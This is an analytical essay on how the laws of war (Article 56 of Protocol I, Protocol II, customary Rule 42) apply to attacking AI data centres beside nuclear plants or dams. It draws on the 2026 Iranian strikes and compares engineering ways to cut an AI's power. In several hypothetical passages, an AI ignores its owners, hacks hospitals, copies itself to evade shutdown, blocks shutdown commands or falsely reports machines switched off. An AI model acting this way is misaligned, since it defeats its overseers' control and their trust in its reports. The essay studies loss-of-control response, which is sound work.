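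States were slow to write a special rule. In the 1950s the ICRC proposed that states agree on immunity for particular dams, but they considered such agreements impractical, especially during a war. The ICRC returned to the subject in Article 49 of its 1973 *Draft additional protocols*, which used the words "attack or destroy". Project Expedite Justice, a legal non-profit, counts ten proposed amendments from 25 states, most of which kept that phrase. The final text has only "attack". According to Bothe, Partsch and Solf, the omission was meant to leave states free to flood their own territory in defence.

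The resulting compromise bans raids like those of 1943 but keeps an exception for dams that an army uses in its operations, as North Korea could have used Hwachon.

### Civil wars and customary law

Two other rules apply where Article 56 does not. Article 15 of Protocol II covers certain civil wars. Rule 42, from a study of customary law for the ICRC, is set out in *Works and Installations Containing Dangerous Forces (Rule 42)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012).

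| | Article 56, Protocol I | Article 15, Protocol II | Rule 42, customary law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | Wars between states that have both joined | Civil wars above the Protocol's threshold | All armed conflicts |
| Standard | No attack that may cause a release and severe losses | The same | Particular care to avoid a release and severe losses |
| Data centre next door | Same ban, if the data centre is a military objective | No special rule | Same duty of care |
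| Exception for military use | Yes, but narrow | None | Not needed, since there is no ban |

Article 15 repeats only the first sentence of Article 56, word for word. It has no exception for a dam or reactor that supports military operations, so on this point the rule for civil wars is stricter than the rule for wars between states. Schmitt finds this strange, since governments usually resist limits on how they fight rebels. But the ICRC's commentary confirms that the drafters wanted a categorical ban.

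Article 15 of Protocol II also lacks the sentence about nearby military objectives. Schmitt concludes that the ordinary rules govern an attack on such an objective, even if the attack risks breaching the dam. In a civil war that met the Protocol's threshold, the army could therefore never bomb a rebel-held reactor if that might cause a release with severe losses. Article 15 would not stop it from bombing a militarily useful data centre fifty metres away, though the proportionality rule usually would. Article 15 would apply if the computers were inside the plant's own buildings, or if the army aimed at the plant's electrical equipment to cut their power, because the plant itself would then be the target.

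Rule 42 is weaker but applies almost everywhere. It requires "particular care" from anyone who attacks a dam, dyke or nuclear power station, or another installation at or near one. This wording implies that such attacks can be lawful. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck found that many military manuals repeat the detailed treaty rules. Some states punish attacks that cause severe losses, while others prohibit attacks on these installations regardless of the losses. Because practice varied, they could show little more than a general duty of care to be binding on every state.

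It is unclear how much Rule 42 adds to the ordinary requirements of proportionality and precautions. Schmitt thinks the general targeting rules govern attacks on dams, applied with extra caution because of the harm a breach could cause. Zeith and Giorgou call Rule 42 a minimum and want planners to account for the uniquely high risk in every judgement about proportionality and precautions. Either way, an air force would have to investigate a data centre beside a reactor much more thoroughly than one on an industrial estate. But if the expected military advantage were great enough, customary law could permit a strike that Article 56 forbids.

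### Which states have to obey Article 56

In *Mitigating the Threat of Attacks on Nuclear Facilities*, Mayhew (2025) counted 174 parties to Protocol I and 169 to Protocol II. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* shows that Andorra has since joined Protocol I. China joined in 1983 and Russia in 1989. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed in December 1977 but never ratified, and Israel and India are not listed.

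Article 56 applies only when both sides are parties to Additional Protocol I, which the United States has not joined. The United States has therefore kept its freedom under the article to attack other countries' power stations, but its own stations lack the article's protection. Russia, for example, could normally attack a military data centre at Susquehanna without violating the article.

#### The American objection

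Michael Matheson, then a deputy legal adviser at the State Department, explained the objection in a 1987 speech. The American military expected that in many international wars it would be important to "attack and destroy parts of an electric power grid", including nuclear and hydroelectric stations. It saw no comparable need in civil wars, so the government did not recommend a reservation to Article 15 when it sent Protocol II to the Senate that year. The United States has not joined that Protocol either. Schmitt reported in 2022 that the Pentagon's Law of War Manual still took the same position. The manual also denied that Article 56 or Article 15 reflects customary law.

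Matheson's argument is about depriving an enemy of electricity, so it gives little reason to refuse protection to a reactor when the target is a single customer next door. An attacker can try to cut off that customer's power without attacking the station. But the United States rejects the whole article, including the sentence on nearby objectives.

#### The British and French declarations

Britain and France both qualified this protection when they joined Additional Protocol I. Britain declared that it "cannot undertake to grant absolute protection" to installations that may contribute to an enemy's war effort, or to their defenders. It promised to take all due precautions and to launch direct attacks only with authorisation at a high level of command. The Dutch Treaty Database records a similar declaration by France, which promised to take the precautions necessary to avoid severe civilian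 losses.

Gaudreau (2003), in *The reservations to the Protocols additional to the Geneva Conventions*, calls these declarations "serious reservations". Almost any large power station may contribute to a war effort, whereas the exceptions in Article 56 require regular, significant and direct support for military operations. In her view, the declarations restore the ordinary test for a military objective, which Article 56 was meant to strengthen. No other state objected. Under the general law of treaties, a state that doesn't object to a reservation within twelve months is taken to have accepted it, though Gaudreau adds that silence doesn't prove the reservation compatible with the treaty's purpose.

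Both declarations deny absolute protection to dangerous installations and their defenders, but neither mentions other military objectives nearby. Read literally, the British declaration would let Britain claim more freedom to attack a reactor than to attack the data centre beside it. British lawyers would surely reject that reading and argue that a state free to attack the station must also be free to attack the data centre. An opponent could still insist on the literal wording.

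Article 56 also bans reprisals against the protected installations and nearby military objectives. Britain reserved a right to respond to serious violations with measures that Articles 51 to 55 would otherwise prohibit, but the reservation does not cover Article 56. Britain therefore could not justify bombing an enemy's reactor as a response to the bombing of a British one.

### Testing the coverage

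A research reactor produces neutrons for experiments and is not an electrical generating station, so Article 56 protects neither the reactor nor a data centre next to it. In *From Iran to Zaporizhzhia* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Janakan Muthukumar, a doctoral candidate at Carleton University, writes that many research reactors run at low power and contain less radioactive material than power reactors, so a release would often be more local, though it could still be grave.

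Past attacks on reactors are a weak guide to how the law applies to a working power plant. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a building in Syria known as the al-Kibar reactor in 2007. Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished Bushehr power plant during the 1980s. Mayhew notes that none of these reactors was operating. A reactor that has never run contains no spent fuel and has hardly any dangerous forces to release, whatever its legal category.

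Whether the article protects spent fuel depends on where the fuel is stored. A storage pool inside a working power station is part of the station, and Zeith and Giorgou list spent-fuel tanks among the components whose destruction could release radioactivity. A separate store elsewhere falls outside the article, however dangerous it is, because it generates no electricity. Muthukumar considers a wide release unlikely from dry casks, the sealed containers that hold older fuel without water. A densely packed pool of hot fuel, however, can be extremely dangerous if it loses its water. The treaty does not distinguish between the two. It is also unclear whether the article covers a closed power station that still stores fuel, since the station no longer generates electricity, but the purpose of the rule is a good reason to include it.

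A small reactor that supplies only a data centre still generates electricity, and Article 56 does not require a minimum size or a connection to the public grid. The "severe losses" condition is harder for a very small reactor to meet. If it contains little radioactive material and stands far from any town, an attacker could argue that even a complete release would not harm enough people. Having a single customer also makes the protection easier to lose. If that customer is an army's data centre, the reactor's whole output supports military work, whereas a plant that feeds a shared grid also supplies many civilian users.

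Schmitt says that destroying a remote dam with little risk to people downstream doesn't cause severe losses. On that view, an attack on a military data centre beside such a dam would come under the ordinary rules. But the attacker would have to look beyond the valley just below the dam, because a flood can destroy other dams on the same river and reach distant towns.

### Agreements not to attack

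Article 56(6) encourages states to make further agreements to protect these installations. India and Pakistan are not parties to Protocol I, but their 1988 agreement forbids "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" the other's nuclear installations. Each year they exchange the coordinates of their nuclear sites, including military ones, but neither verifies the other's list. According to Mayhew, the agreement is the only bilateral treaty on the subject.

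The agreement covers many more nuclear sites than Article 56, because they need not generate electricity and there is no exception for military use. But it does not cover dams, and it applies only to actions aimed at damaging a nuclear site. If Pakistan bombed a data centre beside an Indian reactor and damaged the reactor by accident, it could argue that the data centre was its only target. Article 56 handles that situation better, because it covers attacks on nearby targets that could foreseeably cause a release.

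Article 11 of the Treaty of Pelindaba, which makes Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone, forbids the parties to take, assist or encourage action aimed at an armed attack on nuclear installations in the zone, "by conventional or other means". No other nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty has such a provision. This treaty too binds only its parties, so it would not prohibit the United States or China from attacking a reactor in South Africa.

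Attempts at a worldwide ban on attacking nuclear facilities have failed so far. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union proposed a treaty on radiological weapons. Negotiators spent several years discussing whether it should cover attacks on nuclear facilities, but never agreed on a text. In 1985 the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency resolved that any armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility violates international law. That resolution has political weight but is not binding. Mayhew suggests that a new protocol to the Geneva Conventions could cover all peaceful nuclear facilities and address cyberattacks, but considers stronger binding rules unlikely in the current political climate.

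### Grading protection by hazard

Muthukumar instead proposes changing how states interpret the existing law. They would rank nuclear sites in advance by how much harm an attack could foreseeably cause. The top rank would include operating power plants, high-risk spent-fuel pools, and some sites that reprocess fuel or store highly radioactive waste. There would be a strong presumption against attacking these sites. Lower-risk sites would stay under the ordinary rules, but attackers would have to consider much more carefully the effects on more dangerous sites nearby.

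He would apply the presumption to particular equipment as well as to whole sites. Attackers should avoid the cooling systems for the core and spent fuel, the containment, the emergency power and the off-site power connections. They should prefer temporary or reversible measures where these can achieve the military aim with much less danger. Before using force near a high-hazard site, they should record how a release could happen, which alternatives they considered and what evidence supports any exception they rely on.

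Muthukumar doesn't discuss AI, but his scheme fits a co-located data centre better than the treaty's list of installations does. It would cover a data centre beside a dangerous spent-fuel pool, which Article 56 does not always cover. It would also draw attention to any electrical equipment the data centre shares with the plant. Because it favours reversible measures, an attacker would have to consider disconnection seriously before planning a strike.

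The proposal calls for caution for two reasons. Muthukumar presents it as an interpretation of existing duties, and a government that rejects Article 56 could reject his interpretation too. A formal ranking might also encourage attacks on low-ranked sites, because commanders could treat a low rank as permission. The written assessment is probably the easiest part for states outside the Protocol to adopt. Customary law already requires them to verify targets and take precautions, and a record made before the strike would let others check whether they had.

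## When a data centre beside a reactor or dam may lawfully be attacked

In wartime, an air force that wants to bomb a co-located data centre must first show that the data centre is a military objective. If the strike could release radioactive material or floodwater, and both sides have joined Protocol I, one of the narrow exceptions in Article 56 must also apply. Even then, the strike must satisfy the proportionality rule and the duty to take precautions.

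In March 2026, Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the Gulf, giving lawyers a real case to which they could apply the first of these steps. No reactor or dam was involved, but the same arguments about what makes a data centre a target would apply beside one.

### What Iran hit

On March 1, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Amazon said a drone that landed nearby also damaged a third, in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, it is unclear whether that drone narrowly missed the data centre or was meant for something else. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the firefighting caused further damage.

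In September 2026, Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in one of its three UAE zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Amazon's Bahrain region was still offline. Drones, which carry much less explosive than a large bomb, can evidently put a data centre out of action for months.

Iranian state television said Iran attacked Amazon's data centres "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supports the American military. In July they claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles, in retaliation for an American strike on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear plant. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent confirmation of this claim.

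None of these reasons is enough to make a data centre a military objective. An attacker has to identify the target before firing at it. A company's contracts with an army do not turn all its buildings into targets, and retaliation is a motive rather than a military advantage.

It is not publicly known whether any army used the three data centres. The American military buys cloud services from Amazon but normally requires contractors to keep its data in the United States or on military premises. According to Just Security, any military use of the Gulf sites more likely involved running AI than storing files, because targeting is urgent and sending data over long distances causes delays. UNIDIR also found no public information on whether the sites contributed directly to military operations.

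### Is the data centre a military objective?

The first part of the test, an effective contribution to military action, is fairly easy to meet, though the contribution must be real rather than speculative. In Just Security's analysis, a data centre meets this part by processing military intelligence, supporting operational planning or running military AI. Storing personnel records for an army agency's park rangers would not be enough.

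The second part, a definite military advantage, depends on the circumstances at the time of the attack. This matters for AI because an army can keep using a model after the computers that trained it have been switched to other work. If a data centre trained a targeting model last year but now has only civilian customers, that training does not make it a target. If it still runs the model or trains updates for it, destroying the data centre could bring a definite advantage.

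Many AI systems have copies elsewhere. Just Security and UNIDIR agree that a backup does not stop a data centre from being a military objective. But if the army can restart its AI at another site within an hour, the attacker may gain only an hour, which could hardly justify a risk of radioactive release.

A building can also become a target because of its "purpose", meaning its future use. The United States interprets this broadly. *Unofficial United States Guide to the First Additional Protocol* (Richard, 2019) quotes Pentagon guidance that covers "intended or possible" future use, such as that of a civilian runway an air force might need if it lost its own. Just Security, by contrast, requires near certainty that the military use will happen. The United States also counts contributions to an enemy's ability to sustain a war, not just to fight it.

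The stricter reading suits AI better because almost any large AI data centre could start working for an army at short notice. If possible military use were enough, few of them would remain civilian objects. The United States has designated some AI data centres as defence facilities, which might help an enemy argue that military use is planned, but the enemy would still need evidence about the particular building.

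#### Doubt about what the AI is doing

Under Article 52(3) of Protocol I, attackers who are in doubt must presume that a normally civilian object is not serving the enemy's military action. The United States long resisted this rule. Richard records that the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it "would be unworkable in practice", and the Pentagon's 2016 manual denied that customary law contained any such presumption. The Pentagon changed the manual in 2023, and commanders must now presume that an object is protected unless their information indicates that it is a military objective.

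Attackers are seldom completely certain. Just Security explains that how certain they must be depends partly on the value of the target, the chance of success and the harm to civilians if they are wrong. Because a mistake beside a reactor could do so much harm, an attacker should need better intelligence to strike a data centre there than to strike the same building on an industrial estate. That intelligence will be hard to get, since outsiders can rarely find out which customers a data centre serves, let alone what its AI is doing for them.

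Lawyers disagree about how far the Gulf strikes can be judged on the public record. Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, call them likely war crimes because nothing public indicates that the data centres had a military use. Just Security concludes that the strikes were unlawful if the data centres neither had a military use nor were almost certain to have one, but that the facts needed for a final judgement are missing. This is the safer conclusion, since Iran may have had intelligence that it did not publish. Moffet and Travers also decline, for lack of information, to judge the bombing of at least two data centres in Tehran by American and Israeli forces on March 5. Still, Iran's statement that it struck the Gulf data centres to find out what they did counts against Iran.

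### Data centres with both military and civilian customers

A building is either a military objective or a civilian object. If an army uses part of a data centre for its operations, the whole building can become a military objective. Lawyers disagree about how to count the civilian servers inside.

The United States and Israel leave damage to the civilian parts of a dual-use object out of the proportionality calculation, at least if an attacker cannot hit the military part without damaging the rest. The ICRC and many others count it. Suppose an army rents a tenth of the machines in a data centre. On the American view, destroying the other nine-tenths does not weigh against the attack. On the ICRC's view, all of that damage counts. The attacker must also hit only the military servers, or disable them with a cyber operation, if that is feasible and would bring the same advantage.

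According to Just Security, both views count harm to people in the building and physical harm that foreseeably follows from lost services, such as the death of a patient whose hospital depended on the servers. They do not count inconvenience, such as being unable to open a banking app. Whether a loss of service can ever count without physical harm is unsettled.

Moffet and Travers go further and argue that bombing a mixed data centre may be indiscriminate, because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers. They draw on a Tallinn Manual rule about cyberattacks, in which the attacker might have been able to disable only those servers. Their argument is less convincing for bombing a single building, because if the building as a whole is a military objective, the attack has a specific target. The harm they describe, such as failures of hospitals and water supplies, is better assessed under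 proportionality.

This dispute matters less beside a reactor or dam, because the gravest danger is to people outside the data centre, and harm to them counts under every view. A reactor and a data centre on the same cable are separate buildings, which weakens any argument by an attacker that they are one object. That argument would in any case exclude only damage to the reactor, not deaths from a radioactive release.

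### When special protection ends

Article 56(2) contains three exceptions to the ban on attacks that may cause a release with severe civilian losses:

- (a) A dam or dyke loses special protection only if the enemy uses it "for other than its normal function", and only if that use gives military operations support that is regular, significant and direct.
- (b) A nuclear power station loses it only if its electricity gives military operations support that is regular, significant and direct.
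- (c) Another military objective at or near one of these installations loses it only if the enemy uses it in regular, significant and direct support of military operations.

In each case, the attack must also be "the only feasible way to terminate such support".

A co-located data centre therefore has to be judged separately from its power station. The data centre comes under (c), and its status depends on what its AI does for the army. How it gets its electricity matters only if the attacker wants to hit the reactor, which comes under (b). A data centre could lose special protection while the reactor next to it kept its own.

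Dams are harder to attack lawfully than reactors under these exceptions. Generating electricity is part of a hydroelectric dam's normal function, so on a natural reading the dam would keep special protection even if all its power went to a military AI. A reactor can lose protection, but only because of the electricity it supplies. Abraham Sofaer, then legal adviser to the US State Department, considered this limit unreasonable. In a speech that Richard quotes, he objected that a nuclear power station making plutonium for weapons would stay protected. By the same logic, so would a station that gave a military data centre cooling water and guards but no electricity.

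#### "Regular", "significant" and "direct"

Zeith and Giorgou explain that all three conditions must be met, and that together they are much harder to meet than the ordinary test for a military objective. Support is regular if it is continuous or frequent. Lending an army a data centre for one weekend would not be regular support. Support is significant if it has a real and important effect on the operation. How an army uses the machines it rents may therefore matter more than what share of the data centre they make up. A few racks that direct an air defence network could be more significant than a whole hall that translates training manuals.

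Support is direct if its connection to military operations is close and immediate. Zeith and Giorgou give two examples of power supply that is not direct support. In the first, a plant feeds a grid that the army shares with civilians. In the second, a plant powers arms factories, so it supports military operations only through what the factories produce.

Sofaer reached a different conclusion about arms factories. He took the negotiating history to indicate that a plant loses protection if its power is used to produce arms, ammunition and military equipment, but not if it is used to produce civilian goods that an army might also use. He also complained that the negotiators had ignored the fact that nobody can trace electricity on a modern grid from one plant to one customer. The ICRC advisers' reading fits the word "direct" better, but Sofaer's account of the negotiations is a reason for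 caution about arms factories.

#### A reactor line to a military AI

A dedicated line from a reactor to a data centre solves Sofaer's practical problem, because the attacker can tell where the electricity goes. The reactor's support for military operations may still be indirect, however, because its power reaches them through the data centre, much as power for an arms factory reaches them through the factory.

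The comparison with a factory works better for some military uses of AI than for others. A shell may not reach the front until weeks after it leaves the factory. If a data centre is training next year's model or designing weapons, its work is similarly remote from the fighting. But if a data centre's AI is choosing targets or guiding drones during a battle, a loss of power could affect the battle within seconds, so the reactor's support is probably direct. Neither Zeith and Giorgou nor Sofaer considers this case, so this conclusion extends their reasoning.

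In his Völkerrechtsblog article on nuclear facilities, Muthukumar warns that a loose reading of these conditions would turn Article 56 into "a language of justification". He argues that neither a site's strategic importance nor a general military presence there is enough. Attackers would need credible evidence that the specific safety systems they put at risk were giving regular, significant and direct support of military operations. This test is stricter than the treaty, whose exception for reactors concerns the power the station supplies. Cooling pumps rarely support an army directly, so the test would leave almost nothing of the exception. His demand for site-specific evidence is easier to accept.

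#### "The only feasible way"

Even if a reactor directly supports a military AI, an attacker can usually end that support without hitting the reactor. Zeith and Giorgou suggest disabling parts of the distribution network further along, though they warn that this also carries risks. The data centre and its cable are also smaller and less dangerous targets than the station. Exception (b) could therefore rarely justify an attack on the reactor. Many data centres also have backup generators, so cutting off the reactor's power might not stop the AI.

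An attack on the data centre under exception (c) has to pass the same test. If cutting the supply line or the network cables would end the AI's support for the army, bombing the building is not the only feasible way to do so. An attacker would need a reason to think those measures would fail, perhaps because the cables run underground beside the reactor or the enemy repairs them within hours.

Zeith and Giorgou also mention a warning with a deadline, like the one attackers must give before a hospital misused by the enemy loses its protection. The enemy might use that time to copy the AI to another data centre. The original site would then no longer support military operations, so there would be no reason to attack it, but the AI would still be running elsewhere.

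### What still binds the attacker

An attack can still be unlawful after special protection ends. Under Article 56(3), civilians keep all their other protections, and the attacker must take "all practical precautions" to avoid a release. Zeith and Giorgou add that only the highest levels of command should decide to treat protection as lost.

Proportionality is likely to be the main obstacle. Zeith and Giorgou find it hard to imagine a lawful attack that causes radioactive contamination, because the contamination would spread unpredictably with the weather. A strike that only creates a small risk of a release is harder to assess. Suppose planners estimate a 1-in-200 chance of a release that would eventually kill 4,000 people. Such strikes would cause 20 radiation deaths on average, but any one strike would most likely cause none. The proportionality rule refers to expected harm without specifying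 which figure to use. Counting only the most likely result would ignore the danger that Article 56 addresses, so planners should count at least the average.

Muthukumar argues that planners often cannot know how likely a release is or how far it would spread, and that this makes it more important to check the target and look for alternatives. If they cannot responsibly assess the risk, they should suspend or cancel the attack.

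Precautions affect the choice of weapon and the timing. Zeith and Giorgou advise against explosive weapons whose effects could reach critical parts of the plant or the lines that bring it power. The Pentagon manual, as Richard quotes it, suggests choosing weapons carefully and attacking when the weather would limit the spread of dangerous material. The Gulf strikes suggest a small weapon may be enough to disable a data centre. The strikes also started fires, and a large fire near a switchyard could threaten a plant that the blast had not damaged.

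The people who work at the site also affect whether an attack is lawful. UNIDIR raises the unsettled question of whether civilian staff might lose protection by helping to run a data centre that an army uses. Reactor operators next door would remain civilians, and killing them or driving them away could cause an accident, because a plant needs trained people to keep it safe.

### One data centre, four versions

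Suppose two states at war have both joined Protocol I, without declarations like Britain's and France's. One has a data centre 400 metres from a working nuclear plant. The other can hit the building accurately, but blast or fire could foreseeably disable the plant's grid connection and diesel generators, and the resulting radioactive release would kill many people in nearby towns. The table shows how the law applies to four versions of the AI inside, and what changes for a state outside the Protocol.

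| AI in the data centre | Is the data centre a military objective? | Can the data centre lose special protection? | Can the reactor lose it? | For a state outside Protocol I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian AI | No | The question does not arise | No | Still no lawful attack |
| Military AI on grid power | Yes | Yes, if bombing is the only feasible way | No | Proportionality and particular care decide |
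| Military AI on a dedicated reactor line | Yes | Yes, on the same condition | In theory | Proportionality and particular care decide |
| Harmful AI that serves no army | Probably not | No | No | Probably no lawful attack |

The civilian AI serves banks and hospitals. It may be ignoring its owners' instructions, but that does not contribute to military action. The ban on attacking civilian objects therefore prohibits an attack, without any need to consider Article 56. The result could change if the army started renting machines in the building, or if the attacker relied on the broad American view, which includes contributions that sustain a war.

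In the second version, the AI analyses drone footage every day and proposes targets to the host state's army. That support is regular, significant and direct, so the legality of bombing the data centre depends on whether anything less would end the support. A data centre on grid power may depend on a substation well away from the reactor, and cutting the supply there could be a feasible alternative. If the attacker has tried this and the enemy keeps restoring the power, bombing the data centre might become lawful. The planners would still have to choose a weapon and a moment that made a release very unlikely. The reactor and its switchyard would remain off limits, because power fed into a shared grid is not direct support.

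A dedicated power line strengthens the argument under exception (b) that the reactor directly supports the army, but bombing the reactor would remain unlawful as long as the attacker could hit the data centre or the line instead. If the line connects the data centre to electrical equipment that the plant needs for cooling, a strike on the data centre also becomes more dangerous and harder to justify as proportionate.

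The fourth AI breaks into hospital and bank computers in the attacking state. The host state's army neither directs nor benefits from it. However many people the AI harms, the data centre does not seem to contribute to anyone's military action, so it is probably not a military objective. Even if it were, exception (c) would not apply, because nobody is using the data centre to support military operations. A very dangerous AI can thus have more legal protection than an army's map-reading software. Whether extreme danger could justify breaking these rules is a separate question.

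The fourth case has less clear variants. If the AI disabled the attacking state's air defences for its own reasons, the host state's army would benefit without having asked for it. One lawyer could argue that this is an effective contribution to military action, and another that it is not, because the definition refers to an object's "use" and the army is not using the data centre. Conversely, if a targeting AI stopped obeying its own army and did nothing more for it, the data centre could cease to be a military objective just when both sides had begun to fear the AI.

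#### The same strikes outside Protocol I

The United States, Israel and Iran are bound by customary law rather than by the ban in Article 56. So none of them would have to show that a military AI gave regular, significant and direct support to military operations, or that bombing was the only feasible way to end that support.

States that are party to the Protocol and states that are not would often reach the same result. Neither may attack civilian data centres, and once an exception in Article 56(2) applies, both must follow the rules on proportionality and precautions. Their results could differ when a milder measure is only partly effective. Suppose cutting a cable would end the AI's support for the army for a week, while bombing would end it for six months. A state party would have to consider whether repeated cuts were a feasible way to end the support, and it could not bomb if they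 were. A state outside the Protocol could argue that cutting the cable offered a much smaller advantage, and that it was therefore free to bomb if the expected civilian harm was not excessive.

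## Ways to disconnect the AI, and what each does to the reactor or dam

If bombing a data centre could cause a radioactive release or a flood, Article 56 forbids it whenever a milder measure could feasibly end the data centre's support for the enemy. In peacetime, police and engineers have even stronger reasons to look for a milder measure. The table compares six such measures, assuming the power station is working normally. No published source seems to make this comparison, so most entries come from applying ordinary engineering to the AI case.

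| Measure | Who has to cooperate | Can it be undone? | Effect on the reactor or dam | Effect on the AI at the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's shutdown | The data centre's staff | Yes, within hours | Slight, if the load falls gradually | Stops |
| Opening the data centre's supply breakers | The utility or the power station | Yes, quickly | Sudden loss of a customer, perhaps a reactor trip | Runs until batteries and generators give out |
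| Cutting network links | Telecoms companies | Yes, unless someone cuts the cable itself | None, if the station has separate lines | Keeps computing but cannot reach outside |
| Cutting the regional grid | The grid operator and the government | Yes, over hours or days | Removes off-site power from a reactor | May keep running |
| Cyber operation | Nobody at the site | Sometimes | Slight if it stays inside the data centre | Stops, if the operation works |
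| Retaking the site | Police or troops, and the station's staff | Not if people die | Danger to staff and equipment | Stops once engineers reach the machines |

None of these measures reaches a copy of the AI in another data centre.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Class 0 covers anything up to a single data centre. Class 1 includes shutting down cloud regions and large parts of a network. Class 2 means emergency shutdowns of power and industry over wide areas. Cutting the regional grid would probably fall in Class 2, and the other five measures in Class 0. But these classes can understate the risk beside a reactor, where a step aimed at one building can disturb a plant whose failure would affect a whole region.

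### An orderly shutdown

If the data centre's staff cooperate, they can stop the AI's programs and switch off the machines in stages. The load then falls over minutes or hours, and the power station can send the surplus to the grid or reduce its output. The staff should warn the station's control room first. They should probably then cut the AI's outside connections before they shut anything down, so that it cannot copy itself while they work.

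An orderly shutdown damages nothing and preserves the logs and the stored model for investigators. It is also easy to reverse, which is a drawback if the wrong people get back into the building. An AI that manages the building's computers might block the shutdown commands or report that machines are off when they are still running. The staff would then have to open the breakers by hand.

Gruetzemacher argues that an automatic cut-off should fail safe, disconnecting the AI if the mechanism is disabled. That is a sensible default for the data centre, but a reactor's grid lines need to stay connected by default, because the plant is safer while they are live. Designers would therefore have to keep the AI's cut-off separate from equipment that serves the plant.

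### Opening the data centre's breakers

Opening a supply breaker instantly disconnects a large customer from the power station, which engineers call a load rejection. The turbine still receives enough steam for the full load. On a large grid, the surplus electricity flows to other customers while other stations slightly reduce their output. Without a grid to absorb the surplus, the turbine would speed up, so its controls would reduce the steam flow or divert steam past the turbine to a condenser. If the imbalance is too large for these controls, protective equipment automatically shuts down, or "trips", the reactor.

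Designers plan for trips, which happen occasionally for ordinary reasons. But after a trip, the plant immediately needs power from the grid or its diesel generators.

The size of the disturbance depends largely on the data centre's share of the plant's output. At Susquehanna, the direct supply of 300 megawatts is about 12% of the plant's capacity. The 960 megawatts originally planned would have been about 38%. As long as the plant's own grid lines stay connected, most of the surplus power can flow to the grid.

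Data centres already drop off the grid abruptly without anyone ordering it. They may switch to backup power when a fault elsewhere disturbs the supply, according to Henry's *Large Load Risk*. On July 22, 2026, a mechanical failure took a high-voltage line out of service in northern Virginia. According to PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts disconnected at once. This raised the voltage, and a second group drawing 1,099 megawatts then disconnected. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) puts the total lower, at about 3,800 megawatts, and calls it the largest such event PJM has experienced. Grid operators had not anticipated the loss of about 1,500 megawatts of load after an earlier fault, according to NERC's *Incident Review Large Load Loss*.

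Disconnecting a single 300-megawatt campus would be a small event by comparison. But the second wave in Virginia suggests that if a government disconnected many data centres at once to stop an AI, it could set off further disconnections. Disconnecting the data centres in stages would be safer.

The equipment that let those data centres leave the grid also keeps an AI running after someone opens its breaker. Batteries take over immediately, and diesel generators start within a minute or so, often with fuel for a day or more. To stop the AI sooner, someone has to switch off the generators inside the building. At a held site, the police may have to block fuel deliveries and wait.

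#### Which breaker to open

Stauff, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Analysis of Nuclear-Powered Data Center Scenarios*, describe four ways to wire a co-located data centre to a reactor:

- The data centre has a direct line from the plant and its own grid connection. Cutting its power means opening both.
- The data centre has a direct line but no separate grid connection. One breaker may be enough, but it may belong to the plant.
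- The plant and the data centre form an electrical island. Disconnecting the data centre takes away the reactor's only large customer, so the reactor has to cut its output sharply or shut down.
- The plant has a small grid link for its safety equipment, and the data centre has a large one that doubles as the plant's reserve supply. Opening the large link would take that reserve away.

Stauff and colleagues know of no nuclear plant with the last arrangement, and no civilian US plant that forms an island with a data centre. US rules require at least two independent grid connections for the reactor designs now in use. Still, an engineer from the plant should confirm what else a breaker feeds before anyone opens it. The engineer should make a similar check before anyone shuts off the cooling, since some designs would use steam from the reactor to chill water for the data centre.

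Grid operators sometimes already have authority to cut the supply. Stauff and colleagues report that in Texas, customers that typically draw more than 75 megawatts must be able to reduce their demand in an emergency. The grid operator can also tell a power station to send its full output to the grid instead of to an adjacent customer. The procedures already exist, but these powers are meant for electricity shortages, so a government might need a new law to use them against an AI.

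It is hard to say how much a sudden disconnection adds to the risk of a nuclear accident. In *Considerations for Behind-the-Meter Large Electrical Loads*, Klein (2025) lists sudden load loss and the plant's off-site power supply among the subjects of a study on connecting large customers directly to a plant. In *A Conceptual Risk Assessment Framework for Nuclear Power Plants*, Marchetti and Groth (2026) write that existing risk assessments do not typically cover closely coupled neighbours such as data centres. They propose a method for estimating how much such a neighbour raises the frequency of core damage, but they have not yet applied it to a plant.

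### The heat left after a trip

Decay heat is the main reason to avoid any measure that threatens a plant's electricity. A standard approximation, the Borst-Wheeler formula, gives its size:

P/P0 ≈ 0.066[t^-0.2 − (t+T)^-0.2]

P is the decay heat, and P0 is the reactor's thermal power before shutdown. Both t, the time since shutdown, and T, the time the reactor had been running, are in seconds. According to Hokkaido University's teaching note *Borst-Wheeler関数による崩壊熱の予測精度* (2025), the formula is accurate to within about 20% from one second to about 12 days after shutdown.

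For a reactor with a thermal power of 3,000 megawatts (roughly 1,000 megawatts of electricity) that has run for a year, t is 3,600 and T is about 31.5 million one hour after shutdown. The two terms in the brackets are then about 0.194 and 0.032. Their difference, multiplied by 0.066, is 0.0107, or just over 1% of full power.

| Time after shutdown | Share of full thermal power | Decay heat |
|---|---|---|
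| 1 second | 6.4% | 192 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 32 MW |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 14 MW |
| 1 week | 0.3% | 8 MW |

The first figure agrees with *Modeling Decay Heat with a Simplified Depletion Chain in OpenMC* (2026), which puts decay heat at 180 to 210 megawatts for a reactor of this size. The heat after an hour could boil away about 50 tonnes of water an hour, though it is small compared with full power. After a week, it could still boil away about 12 tonnes an hour.

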